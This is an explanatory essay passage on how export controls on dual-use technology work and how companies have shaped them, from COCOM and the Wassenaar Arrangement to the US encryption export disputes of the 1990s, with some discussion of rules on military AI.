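# Commercial interests in dual-use technology and international rules on military AI

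## Dual-use technology, export controls and rules on military AI

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Examples include machine tools, lasers, encryption software, computer chips and most artificial intelligence (AI). Since the late 1940s the United States and its allies have restricted the sale of such technology to rivals, and governments now also argue about what armies may do with AI. The companies that make the technology usually want to sell it everywhere. This has sometimes led them to help states reach agreements on technology with military uses and sometimes to obstruct those agreements, depending largely on how the rules work.

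Legal definitions of dual-use items vary a little. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers items with civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". The European Union (EU) definition mentions only civil and military purposes, but the EU regulation also requires a licence for surveillance tools that a buyer is likely to use for repression, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *Dual use export controls*. The Council of the EU notes that purely military goods are on a separate list. In this field, "technology" means the know-how to design and make a product, and governments control both the know-how and the product.

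### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on dual-use items. The procedure in the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a chapter of the Export Administration Regulations, depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

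The exporter first checks whether the regulations apply. They do not cover most publicly available technology and software, though they do cover some public encryption software. The exporter then looks for the item on the control list, the technical list of items that need an export licence, and either chooses an entry or asks the Bureau to classify the item, which the Bureau must do. The exporter is responsible for any mistake. Items that match no entry are classed as EAR99 and need no licence unless the buyer, the use or an embargo makes one necessary.

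Whether a listed item needs an export licence depends on the destination. Each entry lists the reasons for controlling the item. Entry 6A007, for instruments that measure gravity, has three: national security, missile technology and terrorism. A chart sets these reasons against countries, and a cross in the relevant box means that the exporter needs a licence for that country unless a licence exception applies. The mass-market exemption, which frees widely sold products from most export licensing, matters a great deal to software and electronics firms.

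Exporters must also check the customer, because end-user controls restrict sales based on who the customer is or what the item is for, rather than on the item itself. In US law, these controls can stop the sale of a product that is not on any control list. The EU also uses end-user controls. In November 2026 it tightened the limits on dual-use sales to 15 Russian entities with links to the defence sector, and it removed one organisation from the list after the organisation gave assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026).

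If the sale still needs a licence, the exporter applies for one. An EU applicant must state the end-user, the country and the intended use, and keep records of its exports for five years. The national authority can license a sale to one customer, or give the exporter a global licence covering several products, countries and customers. For routine sales to close partners such as Japan or Australia, the exporter can use a standing general authorisation instead. Sending an electronic file can also count as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which affects any laboratory with international staff.

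A company that dislikes a control can therefore ask for different wording in one entry, more favourable treatment for one country, a broader exception or a narrower definition of restricted customers. It may publicly accept the principle of a control and still make it ineffective by getting one number changed.

### Munitions and dual-use goods

Export law has a milder licensing system for dual-use goods and a stricter one for munitions. A munition is any item that the government treats as military, whether or not it is a weapon. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains why the difference between the systems matters so much to sellers. A munitions licence covers a particular product for a named customer. Approval could take weeks or months, often longer than businesses allow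 for buying even a major system. Many manufacturers also sell through resellers, who may not know the final buyer or may not want to reveal who it is, so the manufacturer cannot name the customer on the application.

Dual-use licensing, unlike munitions licensing, also gives weight to foreign availability, the degree to which buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not control it. If officials judge a munitions export unwise, they refuse it, even when the buyer can quickly get the same thing elsewhere. Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a stake in looser rules, so their complaints about the effect on trade deserve some skepticism. Their description of the procedure is easier to trust.

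Which control system applies to a product is partly a policy choice. In the 1960s and 1970s, airlines around the world flew Boeing's 707, while military versions served as transports, tankers and intelligence aircraft. The US government knew that a foreign air force could put the civilian plane to military use, but it allowed the exports as a business necessity. Officials considered how Boeing had configured the aircraft and who was buying it. US law classified encryption as a munition until the 1990s, even though banks needed it as much as the military did.

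### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's export control works badly if other countries sell the same goods. Casey gives two reasons why governments coordinate. Coordination keeps buyers from going elsewhere, and it keeps domestic exporters from losing business to foreign rivals under looser rules. Companies make the second argument themselves, usually by calling for a level playing field, where foreign competitors face the same restrictions. These calls grew louder as trade grew. Diffie and Landau observe that in 1950 an export ban cost a US company little, because it had few foreign customers to lose. By 1969 Congress required the president to report to it whenever he restricted exports on security grounds even though the goods were available from foreign suppliers.

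During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc mainly through a committee called COCOM. It was not based on a treaty, and a declassified CIA description calls it a "gentleman's agreement". The members agreed on three lists, for industrial goods, munitions and atomic energy, and each then put the lists into its own law. To sell the most sensitive items to a communist country, a member needed the consent of all the others. The United States used this veto most often, and its partners noticed that it also requested the most exceptions.

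Commercial interest strained COCOM from early on. Western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did, and by the mid-1950s pressure from the European members had shortened the control lists. Companies also broke the rules. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, lists the finances of technology exporters among the factors that weakened the system and describes its worst scandal. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools, which COCOM restricted. The Norwegian trade ministry had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry as older models outside the lists. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to track, and the United States responded by sanctioning the Norwegian supplier and restricting Toshiba's imports.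 The two firms evaded the rules rather than shaping them, but the case shows how far enforcement depended on each exporter's own government.

COCOM's members closed it in March 1994, when the enemy it was aimed at no longer existed. Its successor in 1996 was the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where states reached agreement in December 1995. The Arrangement had 33 founding members and has 42 today, according to its *About Us* page. Members agree on common control lists by consensus and apply them through national law. The lists are a Munitions List with 22 main entries and a list of dual-use goods and technologies in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. Half of the fifth category covers information security, where members wrote a new encryption rule in 1998.

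According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), the United States refused to admit Russia to the Wassenaar Arrangement while Russia kept selling arms to Iran, and other COCOM members refused to start without Russia. The dispute ended in June 1995, when Moscow promised to sign no new weapons contracts with Tehran. The same source says China was not invited because the United States and its allies objected to its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan, among other things. China was still not a member in 2026. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) says China sees the body as hostile and humiliating, and as a spur to self-reliance in defence technology. Israel is not a member either, though it has generally adopted similar controls in its own law.

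The two bodies differ most in how far one member can restrain another.

| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at its end: NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia, Ukraine and India |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Lists | Secret | Public |
| Sale of a listed item | Any member could veto certain exports | Each member decides alone ("national discretion") |
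| Sale that another member has refused | Forbidden | Allowed, with notice to the others for sensitive items |

The last row concerns "undercutting". In 1999 the United States proposed to ban it, and Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the change. US manufacturers had already felt its effect. According to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese customers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. These figures come from a trade magazine with a grievance and need some caution, but national discretion permits that outcome. A US toolmaker in this position would gain from either looser controls at home or stricter ones in Germany. A company that wants a level playing field can therefore end up arguing for a weaker national rule or a stronger international one, depending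 on which looks easier to get.

Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement has become harder to reach since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU adopted the controls anyway, outside the Arrangement. Members still make routine changes, and in 2025 they revised the entries for lasers and cameras and dropped certain temperature sensors, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Non-member countries can also copy the lists, which Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, called a public good. In September 2026 the EU added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its own list. The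 Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) attributes the update to 2025 decisions by Wassenaar and two other groups, and to further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

### Rules on transfer and rules on conduct

The Wassenaar Arrangement governs only the transfer of items. Korzak (2025) stresses in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that it does not restrict their development, production, possession or use. A member can build anything on the Munitions List and use it in war without breaching its Wassenaar commitments.

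Most proposals about military AI are rules on conduct, which limit how armed forces use weapons. A military AI norm is a shared expectation, legally binding or not, about how states develop or use AI in war. States are discussing autonomous weapon systems in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Once activated, these systems select and attack targets without further human action. States also discuss military AI at the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023. Some treaties combine rules on conduct with rules on transfer, such as the ban on chemical weapons, which covers their production, use and transfer.

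Most of the evidence about companies concerns transfer rules, and there are good reasons not to assume it applies to conduct rules. A transfer rule binds the company, which has to classify its products, apply for licences and wait, and may then lose the sale. Because the technology is dual-use, many of the lost customers are civilian. A conduct rule, by contrast, binds armies. Suppose a firm sells the same AI model to banks and to a defence ministry, and states agree that no such system may choose human targets unsupervised. The firm could still sell to all its banks, so even if it fiercely opposed an export control on the model, we could infer little about how it would respond to the targeting rule. Conversely, a drone maker that depends on orders from its own government may not mind export controls much, but may fight hard against a conduct rule that bans its main product.

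Foreign competition also raises different concerns for export controls and military rules. When a country restricts exports, its companies lose customers to foreign rivals and can document the losses. Restrictions on a country's own army raise the worry that a hostile army will gain an advantage, and defence ministries argue that point with more authority than any supplier. The relevant expertise may differ too. Control lists need technical thresholds, and engineers in industry often know best where to set them, whereas the law of war is a matter for soldiers and lawyers. This difference is weaker for AI, since developers know a good deal about how their systems fail.

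Export controls partly overlap with rules on conduct. An end-user control makes a transfer depend on how the buyer is expected to use the technology. For example, the EU considers whether a buyer of surveillance equipment will use it for repression.

### How companies act on the rules

Only states decide the rules negotiated in Vienna and Geneva, so companies try to influence them from outside, most familiarly by lobbying. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, lobbying can work at two stages. Before the control lists change, a government persuaded by industry can block the change by withholding consensus. If the lists do change, the government can still delay or weaken the national regulation needed for the new entry to take effect in its country.

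Technical advice is a quieter and often more effective way for companies to influence the rules. The EU's Dual-Use Coordination Group can consult exporters and set up groups of technical experts. In 1976, J. Fred Bucy, president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired a US Defense Department task force on the export of American technology. Governments need this help, but it can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry gains undue influence over the rules or the body that makes them. Helpful advice is hard to distinguish from undue influence because the same engineers may give both sound and self-interested advice in one meeting. It helps to know whether informed people with no commercial interest wanted the same change.

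A company can also challenge a national rule in court. A judgment binds only that country's government and does not change the international list, but a government that cannot enforce a control at home has less reason to defend it abroad.

Contract terms usually restrict how customers use a product more than export licences do. A seller can forbid certain uses and stop the service if it learns that the customer has ignored the ban. Software companies often keep running the product for the customer, so they have more control over its use than a manufacturer has over a machine it has already shipped.

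Korzak describes how spyware companies can escape licensing by moving offices to a country with weaker rules, a practice observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". The United States can partly counter this with its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software. A company that depends on American tools can therefore remain subject to American law after it moves.

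Finally, a company can refuse to sell to a customer or a whole country even where no law requires it to. Such a refusal is a private export control. Like a public one, it is weaker when another supplier offers an equivalent, because the customer will buy that instead.

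## Encryption as a controlled weapon, 1970s to 1996

For decades after the Second World War, governments bought almost all encryption equipment, and US law treated it as a munition. By the 1970s banks needed encryption too, and computer companies later wanted to build it into ordinary products. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to slow the spread of encryption, first by controlling research and then, more successfully, by controlling exports.

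### Keys and the cost of breaking them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer the key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys one after another until the message makes sense.

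Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. If the month covers every possible key, the computer tries roughly 420,000 keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which halves both times but leaves their ratio unchanged.

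| Key length | Possible keys | Full search by one 1992 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 65,536 months, about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 1.4 million years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 92 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

An attacker can split the search among many machines, so 65,536 of these computers would finish the 56-bit search in a month. This gives governments an advantage over thieves. According to a 1982 newspaper article, *Computers in the secret world of codes*, a machine with a million chips would have cost between $4 million and $20 million. If each chip tried a million keys a second, the machine would test every 56-bit key in 20 hours. A government could easily have afforded one, but most companies probably could not.

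Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, each bit added to a key keeps a message safe for another 18 months. Keyworth and Colton (1996), in *The Computer Revolution, Encryption and True Threats to National Security*, argued from this that any key length written into law would soon be out of date. They also called key length irrelevant, which does not follow, because going from 56 to 128 bits adds 72 doublings, or 108 years at that pace. Diffie and Landau observe that very strong systems seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak ones.

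### Civilian cryptography and the control of research

Encryption reached the civilian market mainly through IBM. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed an IBM design as the standard for unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses. In 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with the key shortened from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, so critics suspected the agency of keeping the code weak enough to break. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* is the public summary of a classified study of these allegations.

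A review led by Representative Jack Brooks concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The council, which advises the US government on science, added that some of the NSA's suggestions made DES stronger against a form of attack that few people then knew about. IBM's willingness does not settle the question of the key, because the company wanted its design to become the federal standard and so had good reason to accommodate the NSA.

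DES sold well, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote incompatible, classified hardware designs. Banks and other industries that relied on DES faced the cost of replacing their equipment. Their alarm helped to bring about the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to the renamed Bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department and has a mandate to support American business. Commercial users had helped to change which agency would set the technical limit, though they did not change the limit directly.

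Several academics, including Whitfield Diffie, invented public-key cryptography in the same period. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, by courier or some other safe route. In a public-key system, anyone can scramble a message with a person's published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it, so strangers can communicate securely over an open line. The best-known version, RSA, works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot readily recover them from the product. Public keys have to be much longer than shared secret keys to give the same protection. The export limits of 40 and 56 bits applied to shared secret keys.

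The NSA first tried to control cryptography at the research stage. Atomic energy law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and officials wanted a similar power over cryptography. In the late 1970s an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional engineering society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. After George Davida of the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent, the government issued him an order under a 1951 law on secret inventions. The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes the letter, which warned him not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The government later lifted the order.

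The NSA also sought a law to limit publication, but this conflicted with the aims of Congress and the Carter administration, according to The Encryption Compendium, a collection of summaries of writing on encryption policy. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education then set up a study group. The NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints, but the group recommended only a two-year trial in which authors could choose to send their papers to the agency before publication.

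The voluntary review began in 1980 and was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting effect on academic work. Kenneth Pierce had earlier argued in a law journal article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, that the system had failed and that Congress should legislate. Both judgments may be fair, since the NSA asked so little of authors that the review could hardly have harmed research or protected secrecy much.

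Funding offered the government another way to supervise researchers. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant that included work on cryptography. The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund this research. Landau complained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians were losing a freedom that physicists had lost with Los Alamos. Universities and individual researchers led the resistance because few companies yet had encryption products to sell.

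### Licensing software as a weapon

After the NSA lost the argument over research, it relied on export licensing. The State Department issued munitions licences, but Altman and McGlone, lawyers who advised clients on export controls, wrote in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that it followed the NSA's advice almost entirely. They wrote that the agency had the greatest technical expertise in government and also the largest stake in the outcome. American law did not restrict the sale or use of encryption at home, so the NSA could limit what foreigners received only by controlling exports.

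The National Research Council compared the munitions rules with those for dual-use goods and found drawbacks beyond the slow approvals and the need to name each customer. The Commerce Department had to decide on a dual-use export within 120 days, while the State Department had no deadline for munitions. A company could not challenge a munitions refusal in court, and it might never learn the reason, because the reason could be classified. Officials assured one company that approval to use its own software to communicate with its own foreign offices would be routine, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

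The NSA and the companies measured the delays differently. The NSA counted from the formal application, and a decision usually came within a few weeks of that. Companies also counted the months they had already spent negotiating with the agency over how to change the product.

The government relaxed the rules in stages from 1983. It moved products that only checked a user's identity or detected altered data to Commerce Department control. Encryption of any strength could also move there if it served only banking or money transactions, since officials accepted that the world's financial system needed protection. Banks were then the main customers for encryption, so this exemption met the largest civilian demand and left the general rule in place for everyone else.

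Software companies had a harder problem, because encryption was only a small part of the products they sold. Customers bought a word processor or a browser for its main functions, and security worked best if engineers designed it in from the start. Few companies made separate versions for American and foreign customers, for reasons Diffie and Landau explain. The typical American computer company sold more than half its products abroad. Two versions cost more to support and had to work with each other, and foreign customers could see that the domestic version was stronger than theirs. Most companies found it easier to sell the weaker product everywhere.

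The National Research Council found this happening in well-known products. The version of Netscape's web browser offered for download had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. The boxed version sold in North America offered keys of up to 128 bits, but far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American buyers could replace it with a stronger one, though the council expected many not to bother. Even the FBI, which did not want encryption to spread, told the council that export controls might well have slowed its sale in the United States.

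Diffie and Landau believe that officials came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The National Research Council treated the domestic effect as a consequence of a policy aimed at foreign users. Intended or not, it let the companies tell Congress that a rule about foreigners was leaving American customers less secure, which was a more appealing complaint than lost revenue.

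### The 40-bit deal of 1992

In 1992 industry won its first general concession for products that kept messages secret. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. A chronology that the National Research Council took from the NSA lists it as an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Under the deal, mass-market software could leave the munitions list automatically if it used one of two approved methods, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key.

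Both methods were RSA's trade secrets, so any manufacturer who wanted the easier route needed a licence from RSA. The company stood to profit from the rule it had helped to negotiate. To qualify, a manufacturer also had to prevent users from altering the encryption. The State Department then sent test data and a key, and the manufacturer had to return the correctly scrambled result. These conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter, and officials could change them without asking for public comment, so other companies and the public whose messages were at stake had no formal say.

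The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would approve only encryption it could easily break, but the council noted that, by this reasoning, customers would reject any strength the agency approved, making agreement impossible.

Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit keys satisfied either side. A month's protection is too short for a company's product plans or personnel files. The NSA mainly needs to sort intercepted messages rather than break a chosen one, and its equipment has a fraction of a second to select which to record. If only a few people encrypt, encryption marks a message as interesting, but if even a few per cent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the agency's storage would fill up with messages it could not sort.

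The 40-bit compromise soon proved weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered a message that Netscape's software had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days after searching a little more than half of the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same, also in eight days, on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. Keyworth and Colton reported that a set of inexpensive chips could break a 40-bit key in about 24 seconds. By the arithmetic above, the same chips would take about 18 days to break a 56-bit key, so the limit that industry wanted next already looked weak against a well-funded attacker.

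### Clipper and PGP

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. Officials feared a mass market in telephones that police could not tap, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip. It used a classified NSA method called Skipjack, whose 80-bit key allowed 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as many possible keys as DES. But federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, which police with legal authority could obtain. This arrangement is called key escrow.

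Almost all the written comments the government received opposed Clipper, but in February 1994 it adopted the chip as a voluntary federal standard. AT&T put Clipper into its telephone. Few other companies did the same, and Diffie and Landau report that most people considered the program a failure. The government bought related equipment for itself, and its 1995 order for 750,000 units for the Defense Department's messaging system specified an escrow-based card. Sellers had little reason to want a product designed for police access. Altman and McGlone, writing about a later version of the idea, asked whether a French company would accept software whose keys an American body could obtain, and whether an American company would accept the reverse.

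Philip Zimmermann's encryption program spread widely without the kind of manufacturer that the Clipper proposal assumed would build the product and could be persuaded to cooperate. Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used much longer keys than export rules allowed. It spread around the world over the internet, generally free of charge. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

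Diffie and Landau suggest one reason, though they were guessing from the timing alone. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not dispute that the constitutional right to free speech protected a book. The distinction between print and disk mattered in practice. When the engineer Philip Karn asked to export a diskette containing the encryption programs from a textbook, the State Department classified the diskette as a defence article, and a federal court refused to review the decision.

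The internet also left companies and individuals unsure what counted as an export. The National Research Council could find no formal answer to who had exported a program, or when, if someone in the United States put it on a server and a foreigner copied it. It found a 1994 letter in which a State Department office seemed willing to accept a file whose name changed every few minutes, as long as a notice beside the current name limited the file to American and Canadian users.

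### The 1996 panel

In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study of encryption policy as a whole, and the Defense and Commerce Departments paid for it. The National Research Council appointed a panel of 16, 13 of whom received security clearances. The chair, Kenneth Dam, had been Deputy Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, and the other members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general and a retired general (National Research Council, 1994).

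The panel also had members from industry, including executives or researchers from Citicorp, Digital Equipment, AT&T Bell Laboratories and the software company Iris Associates. Raymond Ozzie of Iris had testified to Congress in 1993, on behalf of a software trade group, that the controls put billions of dollars at risk. Even so, many opponents of the controls expected a panel with so many former officials to support the government.

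The panel first had to judge whether the controls worked, and it thought both sides were partly right. American companies dominated the software market and few foreign ones offered encryption inside general-purpose products, so restrictions on American exports had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Critics of the controls pointed to a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had found 1,181 American and foreign encryption products by March 1996. The survey team had working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had brochures for. The panel found serious weaknesses when it read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, including a British product that accepted a key of a single character, but American products were not necessarily better. Major powers, meanwhile, used their own strong encryption, which US export law could not restrict. Since most Americans did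 not use encryption either, the panel could not tell how much of its rarity abroad was due to the controls.

The evidence on lost sales was weaker than the companies made it sound. Industry groups had produced very different figures.

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | US company revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
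| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue exposed in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue exposed in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion |

The National Research Council could not establish the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because it was hard to define a lost sale. If a foreign customer never invited an American company to bid, the reason might be the export rules or the price. If a customer rejected an entire office system because its encryption was weak, analysts could count the value of the whole system or only the tiny share that the encryption represented. The Software Publishers Association documented individual cases, including a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to one foreign firm. These cases show that some sellers were harmed,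 but they don't show much about losses across the industry.

The panel still took the companies' concern seriously, because even the lowest estimates came to a few hundred million dollars a year and seemed likely to grow. It also accepted that losing an early sale to a foreign rival could mean losing the customer for years, since switching is expensive once a business has installed software throughout its offices. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, also concluded that controls could hurt American competitiveness, though it found that American companies still dominated the market. Altman and McGlone report that critics thought this study understated the advantage of being first.

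The panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the government should gradually relax export controls without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easily exportable if the manufacturer gave the government full technical specifications. Stronger products could be exported to approved companies that agreed to provide readable copies of their data when the law required it. The panel opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States. Its members with security clearances also agreed that the public could debate the policy reasonably without seeing classified material, which contradicted a common official reply to critics.

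These proposals gave industry less than it wanted. In January 1996 a group of cryptographers had recommended that new systems use keys of at least 90 bits, which at the pace of Moore's law would resist brute-force attack for 51 years longer than DES. But the panel's support for change in the same direction is stronger evidence than the trade groups' support, because it came from former senior officials who had access to secrets and no products to sell. The only evidence for the size of the companies' losses came from the companies themselves.

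Companies also acted before the government did. In February 1996 RSA Data Security, which had helped to make the 1992 deal, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption software written by Chinese government scientists. The National Research Council thought the software might protect secrets better than anything RSA could easily export from the United States, and that the arrangement appeared legal.

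The panel's findings had no immediate effect on policy. A federal court had already ruled, in a suit by the student Daniel Bernstein, that encryption source code was a form of speech. In October the Clinton administration offered easier exports to companies that would develop ways for officials to recover keys, and at the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department. Companies had sought that transfer for years, but Altman and McGlone expected it to change little by itself. The NSA kept its influence over licences, and the Justice Department and the FBI gained a role in licensing decisions for the first time.

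## How the 1998 Wassenaar rule on encryption was made

After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, the companies' main complaint remained that the United States restricted their exports while several other governments let rival firms sell similar products freely. The companies wanted Washington to lift its controls, but the Clinton administration preferred to persuade the other governments to impose controls too. In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to much of what the administration wanted.

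### The exemption for mass-market software

In 1991, three years before it closed, COCOM exempted mass-market software from its controls, and the Wassenaar Arrangement kept the exemption. The OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998) reproduces its text, known as the General Software Note. The Note covered software that shops sold from stock without restriction, over the counter, by post or by telephone, as long as buyers could install it without much help. It also covered software "in the public domain", which the control lists define as software that anyone may pass on freely, even if it is under copyright.

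The Note did not exclude encryption. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called this an accident. He testified that banks, governments and armies had been the main users of encryption in 1991, and that the Note was meant for general programs on personal computers (House Committee on Commerce, *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*, 1999). By 1996 the gap was no longer an oversight. The United States had by then failed to persuade its Wassenaar allies to control such software, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (1999), a law review article by Karim Shehadeh, then a law student.

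Canada, Austria and Belgium followed the exemption. The United States, Australia, New Zealand, France and Russia ignored it for encryption, according to *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* (Taylor, 1998), a message from an Australian campaigner who had spoken to his country's licensing official. A Canadian company could therefore sell a boxed program with 128-bit keys abroad without a licence, while an American company was limited to 40 bits for the same kind of program.

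Microsoft's lawyer Ira Rubinstein described the effects to Congress on behalf of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group (Rubinstein (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Ira Rubinstein*). A British company was selling a 128-bit version of Apache, the most popular program for running websites, and at least six foreign firms sold add-ons that raised American browsers from 40 bits to 128. He also quoted a forecast of $60 billion a year in lost revenue by 2000. An industry group had earlier given the same figure as the top of its range for revenue exposed to the controls, not revenue lost. The add-ons are better evidence because they show foreign firms making money directly from the American limit.

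### The key-recovery offer of 1996

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let the companies export products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery (BIS, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). Key recovery lets a trusted party retrieve a user's key, either for the user or for police with legal authority. The earlier Clipper chip had given this role to federal agencies, but Gore's plan also allowed a trusted party inside the user's own organisation. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length.

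To get a licence, a company had to submit a plan for building and selling key recovery and pass a one-time review. It then had to meet agreed milestones to renew the licence every six months. After two years, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would stop. Two weeks before the announcement, CIA director John Deutch sent Gore changes that Gore had requested to protect law enforcement (Deutch (1996), in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*). They included a "tougher approach" to products without key recovery, starting with the six-month licence.

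President Clinton's order of 15 November 1996 then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and removed much of the benefit companies expected from the move. Dual-use law normally gives weight to foreign availability, the companies' strongest argument, but the order suspended those provisions for encryption. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, and that the government could not disclose the relevant facts, or argue them in court, without revealing secrets. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability, but did not have to. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, the Commerce Department's account of its controls in 1998, quotes this passage in full.

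Rubinstein told Congress that the offer would not work for mass-market software, because the rules required publishers to vet and report on some customers they never dealt with directly. He also thought the government had misjudged demand. In his view, a business might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost the original or left in anger, but only someone intercepting a message would want a spare key to it in transit, since the sender could resend a message that failed to arrive.

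More than sixty companies nevertheless submitted recovery plans. They had to submit one to get a 56-bit licence, so the number shows how much they wanted the licence but reveals little about their interest in key recovery. Reinsch conceded in December 1998 that key recovery was "not a solution for all problems", in a speech that Young (1998) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *Reinsch On Crypto/Wassenaar*. The administration had already dropped the condition in September, when it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery to everywhere except seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in about 45 countries could buy American encryption of any strength.

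### David Aaron's campaign

These changes relaxed American rules but left foreign ones unchanged. Clinton had appointed David Aaron, the US ambassador to the OECD, as special envoy for cryptography to address those. Aaron wanted other governments to harmonise their export controls, build compatible systems for managing keys and help each other's police. He met the most public resistance in Germany, where officials and politicians accused Washington of trying to dominate the encryption market and of using key recovery as a back door for American spies.

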